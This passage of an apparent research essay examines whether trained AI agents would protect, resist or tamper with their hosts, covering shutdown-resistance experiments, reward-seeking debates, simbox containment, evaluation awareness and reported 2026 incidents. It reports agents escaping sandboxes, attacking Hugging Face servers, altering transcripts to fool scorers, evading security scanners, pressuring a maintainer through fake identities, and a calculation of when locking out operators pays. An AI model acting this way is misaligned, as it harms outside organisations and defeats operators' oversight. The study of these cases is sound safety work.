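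But the largest gain in the table, the 155 days from eliminating disk failure, doesn't require influence over anybody, since an operator would probably install a second disk if the agent asked. Rosenthal and colleagues advise designers to weigh the cost of each defence against the loss they are prepared to accept. An agent that has to pay for its defences would do the same, and might stop adding them well before it tried to influence the law.

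### Copies instead of control

The cheapest way to protect a repository is usually to keep another copy, which doesn't require influencing a budget or a law. Suppose two copies sit on separate machines, each with a 0.1% daily chance of permanent failure, and the goal counts a day as green if at least one copy passes. If the failures are independent and nobody replaces a lost copy, the expected total over 1,000 days is about 832 green days, more than if there were one machine with half the risk. If somebody replaces a lost copy by the next day, the result is lost only when both copies fail on the same day, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day. The expected total is then about 999.5 green days.

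These calculations assume that failures are independent, which is hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues describe a study of 368 disk drives at the University of California, Berkeley, in which many faults were related. A single power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, a backup centre across the river took over as planned. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and eventually it could not keep running unattended.

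In the example above, two copies in one building with the same operators and owner would share every threat except disk failure. Adding more copies there could never raise the expected total above 787. Exceeding that limit requires copies in different buildings, with different administrators and sources of money.

The preservation system LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") provides this kind of independence. Rosenthal and colleagues, who worked on it, report that 6 to 80 or more libraries hold a copy of each item. Each library owns, runs and pays for its own machine, so no single password, mistake or budget cut can destroy everything. Rosenthal and colleagues think preservation systems should never put all their copies under one administration.

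An agent that wants its repository to last has a serious reason not to control everything the repository depends on. Taking over the power supply, the passwords and the budget would remove several threats, but it would also make everything depend on the agent, so a fault in the agent could destroy every copy. The repository would often be safer if many independent people had copies and their own reasons to look after them. For a time-zone library, publishing the code might be enough.

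Copies are useful only if they satisfy the agent's goal. If the goal is about one particular test server rather than any machine that holds the repository, an exact copy in another city doesn't help. Even a replacement disk helps only if the repaired server still counts as the same machine. An agent with this narrower goal can't avoid a budget cut by moving its work, so it has to persuade the owners, resist them or accept the loss. A developer can therefore reduce an agent's stake in one machine by making clear that a copy elsewhere counts.

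This has its own risk, because an agent that values copies might put them on computers it has no permission to use. Hidden copies may not be very useful, however. Baker and colleagues describe a large IT company that closed a research lab and had its projects copied to tape and sent to another lab. Few people knew about the tapes, and by the time researchers wanted some of the data, nobody could tell which tape held what. If the goal is that the tests run every night, a secret copy is even less useful, because somebody also has to run the tests.

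### Why resisting operators may not pay

Some threats come from people who want to switch the system off, and copies may not help if those people intend to delete them too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a model of this situation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. If the agent leaves a shutdown button alone, somebody will press it with probability g. The agent can instead lower this probability to f or raise it to h. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

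One of the six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care how it treated the button, only about what follows. Preventing shutdown in this model therefore has no cost except through its consequences, and for the coding agent these could be severe. Suppose the disk and the power supply are safe, so that it expects 864 green days. It could try to lock out the operators, which would raise the total to 929 if it worked. But there is a chance d that they notice at once and switch it off for good. The attempt is worthwhile only if

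(1 − d) × 929 > 864

so the chance of being caught has to be below about 7%. For a goal that covers ten days, it has to be below 0.1%, but for one with no end date it can be nearly 50%. A failed attempt may also make accidents more likely. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that operators who are under stress from one problem are far more likely to make mistakes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a system that would do better by continuing will resist an interruption only if it has actions that can affect the interruption and a policy that uses them.

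Thorstad argues that a shutdown request can also change what an agent believes about its own work. Suppose the coding agent expects 600 more green days if it continues and 500 if it stops and the developer takes over. Then she asks it to stop. If her request leads the agent to see a one-in-four chance that its latest change will soon ruin the repository, it now expects only 450 green days from continuing, so it does better to stop.

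This wouldn't help if the agent knew that she was stopping it to save money and that nobody would look after the tests. It would then need some other reason to care about her wishes. Thorstad thinks agents' other goals may give them one. The protection argument is strongest for an agent that cares only about green tests, but it doesn't show that developers will build one.

Thorstad reviews some evidence of language models resisting shutdown to finish a task. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

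A team at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. Models trying to survive should have been more likely to resist after hearing this, so the results fit better with models that were trying to finish the task and were unsure which instruction took priority. As Thorstad notes, these experiments used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, so they provide little evidence about agents with long-lasting goals.

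Another approach is to remove the agent's interest in how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to have preferences only between runs of the same length. In the calculation above, the gain of 155 green days comes entirely from making longer runs more likely, so such an agent would see no benefit in reducing the risk of shutdown.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to get three more steps and collect extra coins. The trained agents choose the short and long games equally often, however many coins the long one offers. A coding agent trained this way wouldn't fight its operators to keep running, but it would also have no reason to ask them for a second disk if a disk failure would end its run.

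## Which goal a trained system acquires, and what it knows of its host

The arguments about tampering and protection start from a stipulated goal, but developers can't stipulate a language model's goal. They choose the tasks and the scoring, and the goal the model acquires depends on which cases it saw in training and which patterns it learns most easily.

### Goals that earn the same reward

Suppose the developer trains the coding agent on 10,000 broken repositories and gives it a reward of 1 whenever the test server posts "tests passed". Nearly every successful episode satisfies the abstract, physical and record readings at once. An agent that aims at any one of them earns the same reward, so the scores give no reason to expect one aim over another.

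*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a small experiment in which the experimenters trained a neural network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. The goal "get the cheese" would have earned just as much reward during training as going to the corner, and so would the odder rule "get the cheese if it is in the top right, and otherwise avoid it". Kokotajlo attributes the outcome to inductive biases, a learning system's tendency to pick up some patterns more easily than others. He thinks predicting them is still closer to an art than a science.

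More varied training can remove a particular ambiguity. Cotra, in the *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, discusses an agent that learned to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow, and the agent later preferred yellow objects to gems. If the gems had come in many colours, colour would no longer have gone along with reward. The developer of the coding agent could likewise add episodes in which the readings come apart:

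| Training case | What earns the reward | Aim that loses out |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty test program always reports "tests passed" | Code that passes on a separate machine | The message on the team's page |
| The code is right, but a memory fault keeps producing a failure | Submitting the code without waiting for a clean run | A clean run on this server, or the message |
| The server dies halfway through, and a copy of the repository exists elsewhere | Finishing the repair on the copy | The state of this particular server |

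These cases share a weakness. Every score the developer uses, including the separate machine's verdict, is a reported result, so an agent that aims at whatever number its developers finally record will do as well in all three rows as an agent that wants the code to be right. A hidden check changes where the result is recorded, but the reward still depends on that record.

Cotra makes this point about safety training in general. She imagines an AI system called Alex that talks to people who know little, while better-informed people judge its honesty. This is meant to teach Alex to be honest with everyone, but Alex could instead learn to act as if the best-informed judges its developers can provide are always watching, and go on misleading people about anything those judges would get wrong. Such training changes which strategy earns the most reward, but Cotra doubts it would stop Alex from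 aiming at reward.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Kokotajlo gives the main argument for expecting a trained system to care about its score. If the system has any other aim, pursuing that aim will sometimes lower its reward in training, and training will then push it towards caring about the score. Cotra adds that if a system tries an exploit, even as an experiment, and it succeeds, the reward strengthens whatever led the system to try it. A later punishment may not fully reverse this.

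The strength of this pressure depends on how often the aims conflict. Suppose a fault in the test program affects one episode in a thousand. In those episodes, an agent that exploits the fault gets a reward of 1 and an honest agent gets 0, so the exploiter's average reward is only 0.001 higher. Kokotajlo lists this among the counterarguments, since training has a finite number of steps, so rare conflicts may never matter. He also notes that people learn partly from reward signals in the brain but are mostly not obsessed with those signals.

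Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the expectation more thoroughly. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which need not be about reward. He imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about trash, bins and arm movements, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward and still not want to press it. It may even prefer not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and it would then put less trash in the bin.

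Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. Such a coding agent would prefer a forged "tests passed" to a repaired library that nobody scores. He agrees that training selects for high reward, but says it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as strongly as agents that seek reward. Mathematical proofs show that certain learning methods end in a reward-maximising policy, but Turner thinks their conditions don't hold for real agents, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

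Turner confined the argument to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without learning a model of the surroundings. One critic answered that even such a method could produce a network that plans towards reward internally. Turner has since conceded a point that matters more for coding agents. A language model already understands the idea of reward when this training begins, so it may already do some reasoning about reward that the training could strengthen. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

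Cotra and Turner disagree partly about who has to supply the details. Turner wants a specific account of how thoughts about reward would come to dominate, while Cotra wants one of how training would miss a strategy that scores better. She says she would be moved if researchers could repeatedly do things like show that a model recognises red, reward it for approaching red things, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. One success would mean little to her, because she is asking whether anyone understands how training falls short.

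The cheese experiment and the earlier one in which an agent hoarded keys both show that a trained system need not pursue its reward. In REALab, however, standard agents learned to go straight for the blocks that stored their reward. Turner's essay allows for this, since it recommends keeping the reward button out of an agent's reach early in training, when the agent might press it by accident. Whether a system learns to aim at the record of its reward may depend a good deal on how easily it could stumble upon tampering during training.

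Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in a hypothetical future AI that does the work of research engineers. For reward or something close to it, they gave 50%, 5% and 20%. For things that were merely correlated with reward in training, including resources and power, they gave 50%, 80% and 50%. The figures needn't add up to 100% because more than one goal can feature prominently. Kokotajlo calls the figures guesses, and the estimates for reward differed by up to a factor of ten even though the three had thought about the question together.

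All three gave at least 80% to what Kokotajlo calls an if-else compromise, in which a system pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in others. The coding agent might care about correct code while it can make progress, and about the message once it is stuck. Its developer could watch it repair hundreds of libraries without learning anything about its goal when stuck.

Kokotajlo also distinguishes two goals that "aiming at the score" could mean. A system may want to receive the reward, or it may want to act in ways that the training process would have rewarded. Only the first goal gives it a reason to rewrite the program that does the scoring. A system with the second goal resembles the agents that judge their plans by their present objective, and it can keep that goal after training and rewards have ended.

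### A radio that nobody asked for

An agent that aims at a record still needs a way to find the machinery that produces it. Knowing about computers is the obvious way, but a search process can also exploit its surroundings without knowing anything, as one did in the accident that partly prompted Mennen's post about toy worlds.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe the experiment. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, and he wanted to do without one. He connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and had a genetic algorithm choose the switch settings. An algorithm of this kind generates many candidates, keeps the better ones, and mixes and randomly alters them to make the next generation.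 Each candidate was a real circuit on the board, and its score came from its measured output. For any signal above 60 cycles a second, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency over 20 readings, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of those readings, and k is a scaling constant. The fraction rewards steadiness, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. Layzell included a because ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. Without some credit for any output, even noise, the early generations would have had nothing to improve on.

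Ten of the twenty runs produced a working oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays a changing voltage, showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which stayed steady for the two milliseconds that the readings took. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as an aerial. The scoring formula ignored where a signal came from, so a received signal counted as much as a generated one.

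Other circuits relied on their surroundings in stranger ways. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope, because they used it as a path for current. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. They worked again when Layzell set the circuit up afresh, whether the iron was on or off, but only if he set the switches in the same order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change the output frequency by 30%.

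The genetic algorithm handled only switch settings and scores, and had no representation of computers, radio waves or the laboratory. It still found a solution that used its physical host, through physical trial and error, without any candidate circuit needing knowledge or goals.

Trial and error of this kind has a limited range, however. The search could find the radio signals because a slightly better aerial gave a slightly better score within two milliseconds. No comparable series of small improvements leads from ten transistors to the laboratory's budget. I expect blind search to reach the nearest layers of a host, where effects are quick and partial success improves the score, but only very rarely its operators or owners.

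Bird and Layzell think nobody could have produced the radio in a simulation, because a programmer has to specify in advance what can affect a simulated circuit. When they simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated versions didn't oscillate. This supports Mennen's preference for testing designs in a model.

### Whether a chess program could affect its machine

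A program that searches only legal chess positions looks like the opposite of Layzell's board. Contributors to AI safety forums disagreed about whether real chess programs support Omohundro's argument about a chess player.

The sceptics pointed out that chess programs now beat every human and find plans no human would, yet nobody has seen one shut down other programs to free up computing power. One of them argued that training wouldn't produce this, because many different goals look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal moves, and few of them would still look like it in the wider world. Training never rewards the program for considering anything beyond the board, so any part of the network that did so would be wasted. Another contributor argued that if the program's objective is a fixed function of chess positions, it can't do anything dangerous, even if nobody understands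 the function in detail.

The best reply described how a chess program might shut down other programs without having a concept of them. Its example was AlphaZero, in which a neural network guides a search through possible continuations of the game. Wider searches use more memory. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may end a program to free space, and it doesn't always pick the one that caused the shortage. If it ends a different program, the chess program can use the freed memory to examine more positions and play better. Training could then reinforce a habit of searching very widely early in the game, even though the program would make only legal moves.

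The contributor admitted that AlphaZero's network might be unable to detect the benefit, and that the scenario better fits variants in which the network directly controls how the search expands. The sceptic replied that all of this depended on details of memory management. A programmer who thought about those details could prevent the problem by capping the program's memory, the sceptic argued, but one who had only read theorems about goals would probably never think of it.

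Both sides are partly right. Restricting the program to legal moves limits what it outputs, but computing those moves uses memory, time and power, which can affect the rest of the machine. The imagined chess program is like the radio in that its search would find a physical side effect that happened to raise its score. But the story is hypothetical, it needs several unlikely conditions at once, and a memory cap would prevent it. It doesn't support the idea that a chess program would form plans about its operators.

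### Raising AIs that have never heard of computers

A language model has read about operating systems, test servers and the companies that run them before it starts its first sandboxed task. It can therefore infer that a certain file probably produces the "tests passed" message without finding it by chance, and it can consider routes that a blind search would miss. Cotra's Alex might edit the logs that human evaluators read, change their website so that a "thumbs down" is stored as a "thumbs up", or bribe an employee with ideas that would earn him a promotion. Cotra calls this more speculative than ordinary flattery and deception, partly because such opportunities may be rare and people would severely punish attempts to use them. But all of these routes, whether through files or operators, depend on knowing that the host exists.

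Designers might therefore try to keep an AI ignorant of its host. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes raising AI systems inside simulation sandboxes, or "simboxes", which are simulated worlds that the AIs can't recognise as simulations. A simbox would usually have a fantasy setting, with magic in place of technology, and its inhabitants would have no words for "computation" or "simulation". Their senses would suit the simulated physics, so our world would look as unreal to them as a cartoon does to us.

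The purpose is to test whether a given design produces agents that care about others. Agents would grow up, cooperate and compete until one of them gained overwhelming power. It might then have to choose between giving up its own life to bring all the others back and ruling forever at their expense. Human judges would score the choice. The agents would never know they were being scored, so they couldn't adapt their behaviour to please the judges.

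Cannell argues that agents can be contained by limiting what they know, rather than how clever they are. A genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best have become another Plato, and wouldn't have built a computer. He concedes that a moderately superhuman AI could be hard to contain if it had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation. He advises against testing such an AI, mainly because that knowledge would spoil the test.

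A belief in divine judgment could spoil the test too. An agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour after death has a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges couldn't tell that selfishness from kindness. Cannell would prefer worlds without such beliefs. Failing that, he suggests religions whose rules have little to do with kindness, so that the judges wouldn't mistake obedience for kindness.

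*Blog post review* (2022), a sympathetic discussion of the proposal, doubts that developers would have enough computing power for it. A small village may be enough to reveal a psychopath, but showing how an AI treats outsiders takes a much larger society. Simulating only what the AI is looking at would save a lot of computing power, though the reviewer isn't sure it would save enough. The apparent size of the world is also a problem. An AI that sees few resources may be less ambitious than it would be in our world, while one that sees a whole universe may try to build something the simulation can't support. It might then discover that it is in a simulation. The reviewer thinks it would be natural to have the simulation shut down before that happens.

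The reviewer is fairly confident that researchers could contain such AIs if they made it their first priority, but less confident if they had to trade containment against realism and speed. A commenter thought it would be harder to supply the intelligent, humanlike companions that the test needs for the AI to treat well or badly than to supply the computing power. The commenter saw no way to get such companions without first copying human minds into computers.

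An agent that knows nothing about computers could also find an exploit by accident. It might discover that casting two spells in a certain order makes gold appear, as with the Super Mario bug, without knowing that computer memory exists. And if a simulation is rich enough for a realistic test, an AI may be able to describe it more briefly by supposing that a host exists.

Designers can't keep a coding agent ignorant of its host. To repair a library, the agent must know what files, operating systems and tests are, and this is already a good deal of knowledge about its host. They could still withhold details, such as which machine runs the final tests.

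### Models that recognise a test

One measurable part of this knowledge is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions about whether the record came from a test, and its score was the share of answers indicating that it did.

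AUROC, the measure used to summarise the results, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models.

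The measurement depends on which records and questions are used. Every judge rated records produced by Claude models as more like real use, and which model had produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real use. A fixed set of questions also understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues corrected for both. A larger limitation is that they asked the models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question while it is working.

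Some models mention unprompted that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat the rate of these remarks as a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may not mention every test it recognises.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for internal signs that six open models recognise evaluation. They used sixteen pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference in a model's internal activity between the two gave them a direction for scoring new prompts. At the best layer of every model, these scores separated honesty-test questions from real users' conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

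At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal score barely predicted which answers would show it. But when the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side, it generally said more about being tested. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, the distinction was already present before any training as an assistant. It may come largely from human-written text, but test questions also differ from real conversations in style, and the internal score may partly reflect that difference.

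A model can recognise a test without knowing which machine computes the score or who administers the test. But this recognition shows that developers can't assume the ignorance Cannell's proposal depends on. Current models have the concepts of a test and an evaluator, and can often apply them to their own situation.

This makes it harder to find out which goal a system has. Kokotajlo suggests that developers could expose a reward-seeking system with honeypots, which are planted situations where it really would earn a high reward for doing something its instructions clearly forbid. Suppose the coding agent's goal is to get the message, and its developer plants a hundred chances to forge it. If the agent recognises eighty of them as traps and behaves well in those, the developer sees twenty forgeries and still catches it. If it recognises all hundred, its record is the same as that of an agent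 whose goal is correct code. Punishing it for the twenty forgeries might teach it to leave the test program alone, or it might teach it to recognise the remaining traps.

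## How far agents given sandboxed tasks have reached into their hosts

Agents sometimes come across real chances to tamper, not just ones developers have planted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each reported that agents working on sandboxed tasks had acted on computers or people outside the sandbox. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta said one of its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

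Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a computer system set up for the purpose. Such an agent is looking for weaknesses, so it is more likely than the coding agent to find one in its own sandbox. The testers had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent repairing a library would behave this way, but they contain evidence about what agents were after when they reached outside their sandboxes.

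### An attack that began with impossible tasks

The largest case involved ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a target program using one specified weakness. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail. A successful agent obtains a "flag", a piece of secret data that it submits as proof. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox without internet access, but the agents could download software packages from a shared internal server.

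OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces earlier trouble with that server back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to break into the package server to get the files, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information they had shared on it.

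On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server, and one of them created a permanent account on it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call decided the run didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic knocked the server out on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the following week. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one that had concluded its task was impossible left a message on the package server asking others for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the message board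 that grew from this, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. But within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. If they had submitted those flags, they could have gotten a perfect score.

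The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine each agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning and actions, to see whether it had obtained the flag in the intended way. They therefore expected that submitting a flag obtained any other way would fail. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had implemented no such check. The agents called any agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they expected the check to count this against it.

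This is close to an experiment that separates readings of a goal. An agent that wanted only to possess the flag already had it, and one that wanted to break into the target as instructed had nothing left to do except report that it couldn't. The agents on the board instead worked on whatever they believed would produce a passing verdict. Some tried to replace their targets with easier ones, some to alter transcripts, and some to interfere with the grading. How far they reached depended on their mistaken belief about what computed the verdict.

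The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them. The next morning, it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined in. By OpenAI's count, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

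Nothing at Hugging Face determined the agents' scores, so strictly speaking Hugging Face wasn't part of their host. One agent, which had handed out hundreds of assignments on the board, hoped that Hugging Face's machines also ran the ExploitGym targets. It sent other agents to check, and when they found no sign of this, it seems to have lost interest in the attack.

A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

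### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early coverage gave a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues tested this by having AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
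|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI systems had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of someone else's attempt might both contain a solution and show how the attempt was graded. They hadn't had time to check the classifications in detail.

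The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another admitted that the attack was out of scope, but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. One agent refused to join. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A fellow agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that proposed it seems to have accepted the veto. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

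At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% altered parts of them, though only in small and obvious tests. In every case the investigators saw, the reason was to get past the automated scorer, so the agents didn't seem to have set out to fool people. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step.

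### Agents that risked their own score

A goal limited to an agent's own run doesn't explain everything on the board. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns about the scorer at that point. Some agents still set up experiments that would report to other agents after their own runs had ended. Others tested ways of resetting their targets, even though they knew a failure would leave them with no target to attack. Coordinators recruited agents with little computing budget left for these tests and sometimes pressured them to proceed.

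Suppose an agent has a probability v of passing if it carries on, and an experiment has a probability r of ruining its run. Running the experiment lowers the agent's chance of passing by v × r, and an agent that cares only about its own score gains nothing in return. But many of the volunteers thought they were poisoned, so they estimated that v was close to zero. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own utility might already be near zero. When an agent has so little to lose, even a slight wish to help the others would be enough to make it volunteer.

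Other agents had more to lose. One expected its run to end if its own attempt succeeded and recognised that a report would then be no use to it, but added the report anyway. But the agent that first proposed such experiments put the risk to its own task at more than 10%, judged the benefit to the others too small, and deleted its experiment minutes before submitting.

The agents' helpfulness may have come from training. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and one researcher told the investigators that this could explain why agents accepted assignments from the board. The agents may have treated messages from other agents much like instructions from a user. Or they may have had a goal that went beyond their own runs, such as getting as many agents as possible to pass. Wijk and colleagues' evidence fits both possibilities.

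### How reliable the account is

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied agents that had used the message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so their findings describe what agents did after discovering the board, not what a typical agent did. Their terms covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the training incidents in May, the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

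OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

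The most serious limitation is that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did so because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had lied. These problems cast considerable doubt on the table of motives, but little on the number of messages, which only had to be counted.

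### Targets that the models took for simulations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of one of three outside organisations. As in ExploitGym, each model had to find a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that had built the tests, so the models didn't have to break out of a sandbox to reach those systems.

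In four of the six runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real company's website. The model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one, extracted login details from its systems and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

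In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model needed an email address to open a registry account, and it tried and failed to get money for a phone number to register the address. Seeking money for this purpose, several steps removed from the flag, is the kind of instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Early on, the model had noted that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

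The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic treats the three cases as closer to failures of setup than of alignment, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic was judging its own models, and was still discussing an outside review with METR at the time. Its judgment fits the research model well, since stopping meant giving up the flag, but fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after its main excuse no longer held.

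### Pressure on a volunteer's project

AISI's agents also had real internet access, but the testers had deliberately allowed it so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, across seven models, in which an agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

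In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

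The agents used access that the testers had left open and went further than the testers expected, but none tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its systems. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its behaviour shows what it was prepared to do to a simulated person, which is still concerning, but for a different reason. In September, AISI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted unsanctioned attacks of this general kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

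### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder incident, outside cybersecurity testing, in which an internal model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Its operators had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions and posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries credited it.

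Earlier models had given up on this step when the sandbox stopped them. In a different task, the newer model saw that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, tried to retrieve them, and worked around a security scanner that blocked its first attempt. OpenAI suspended the model, added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

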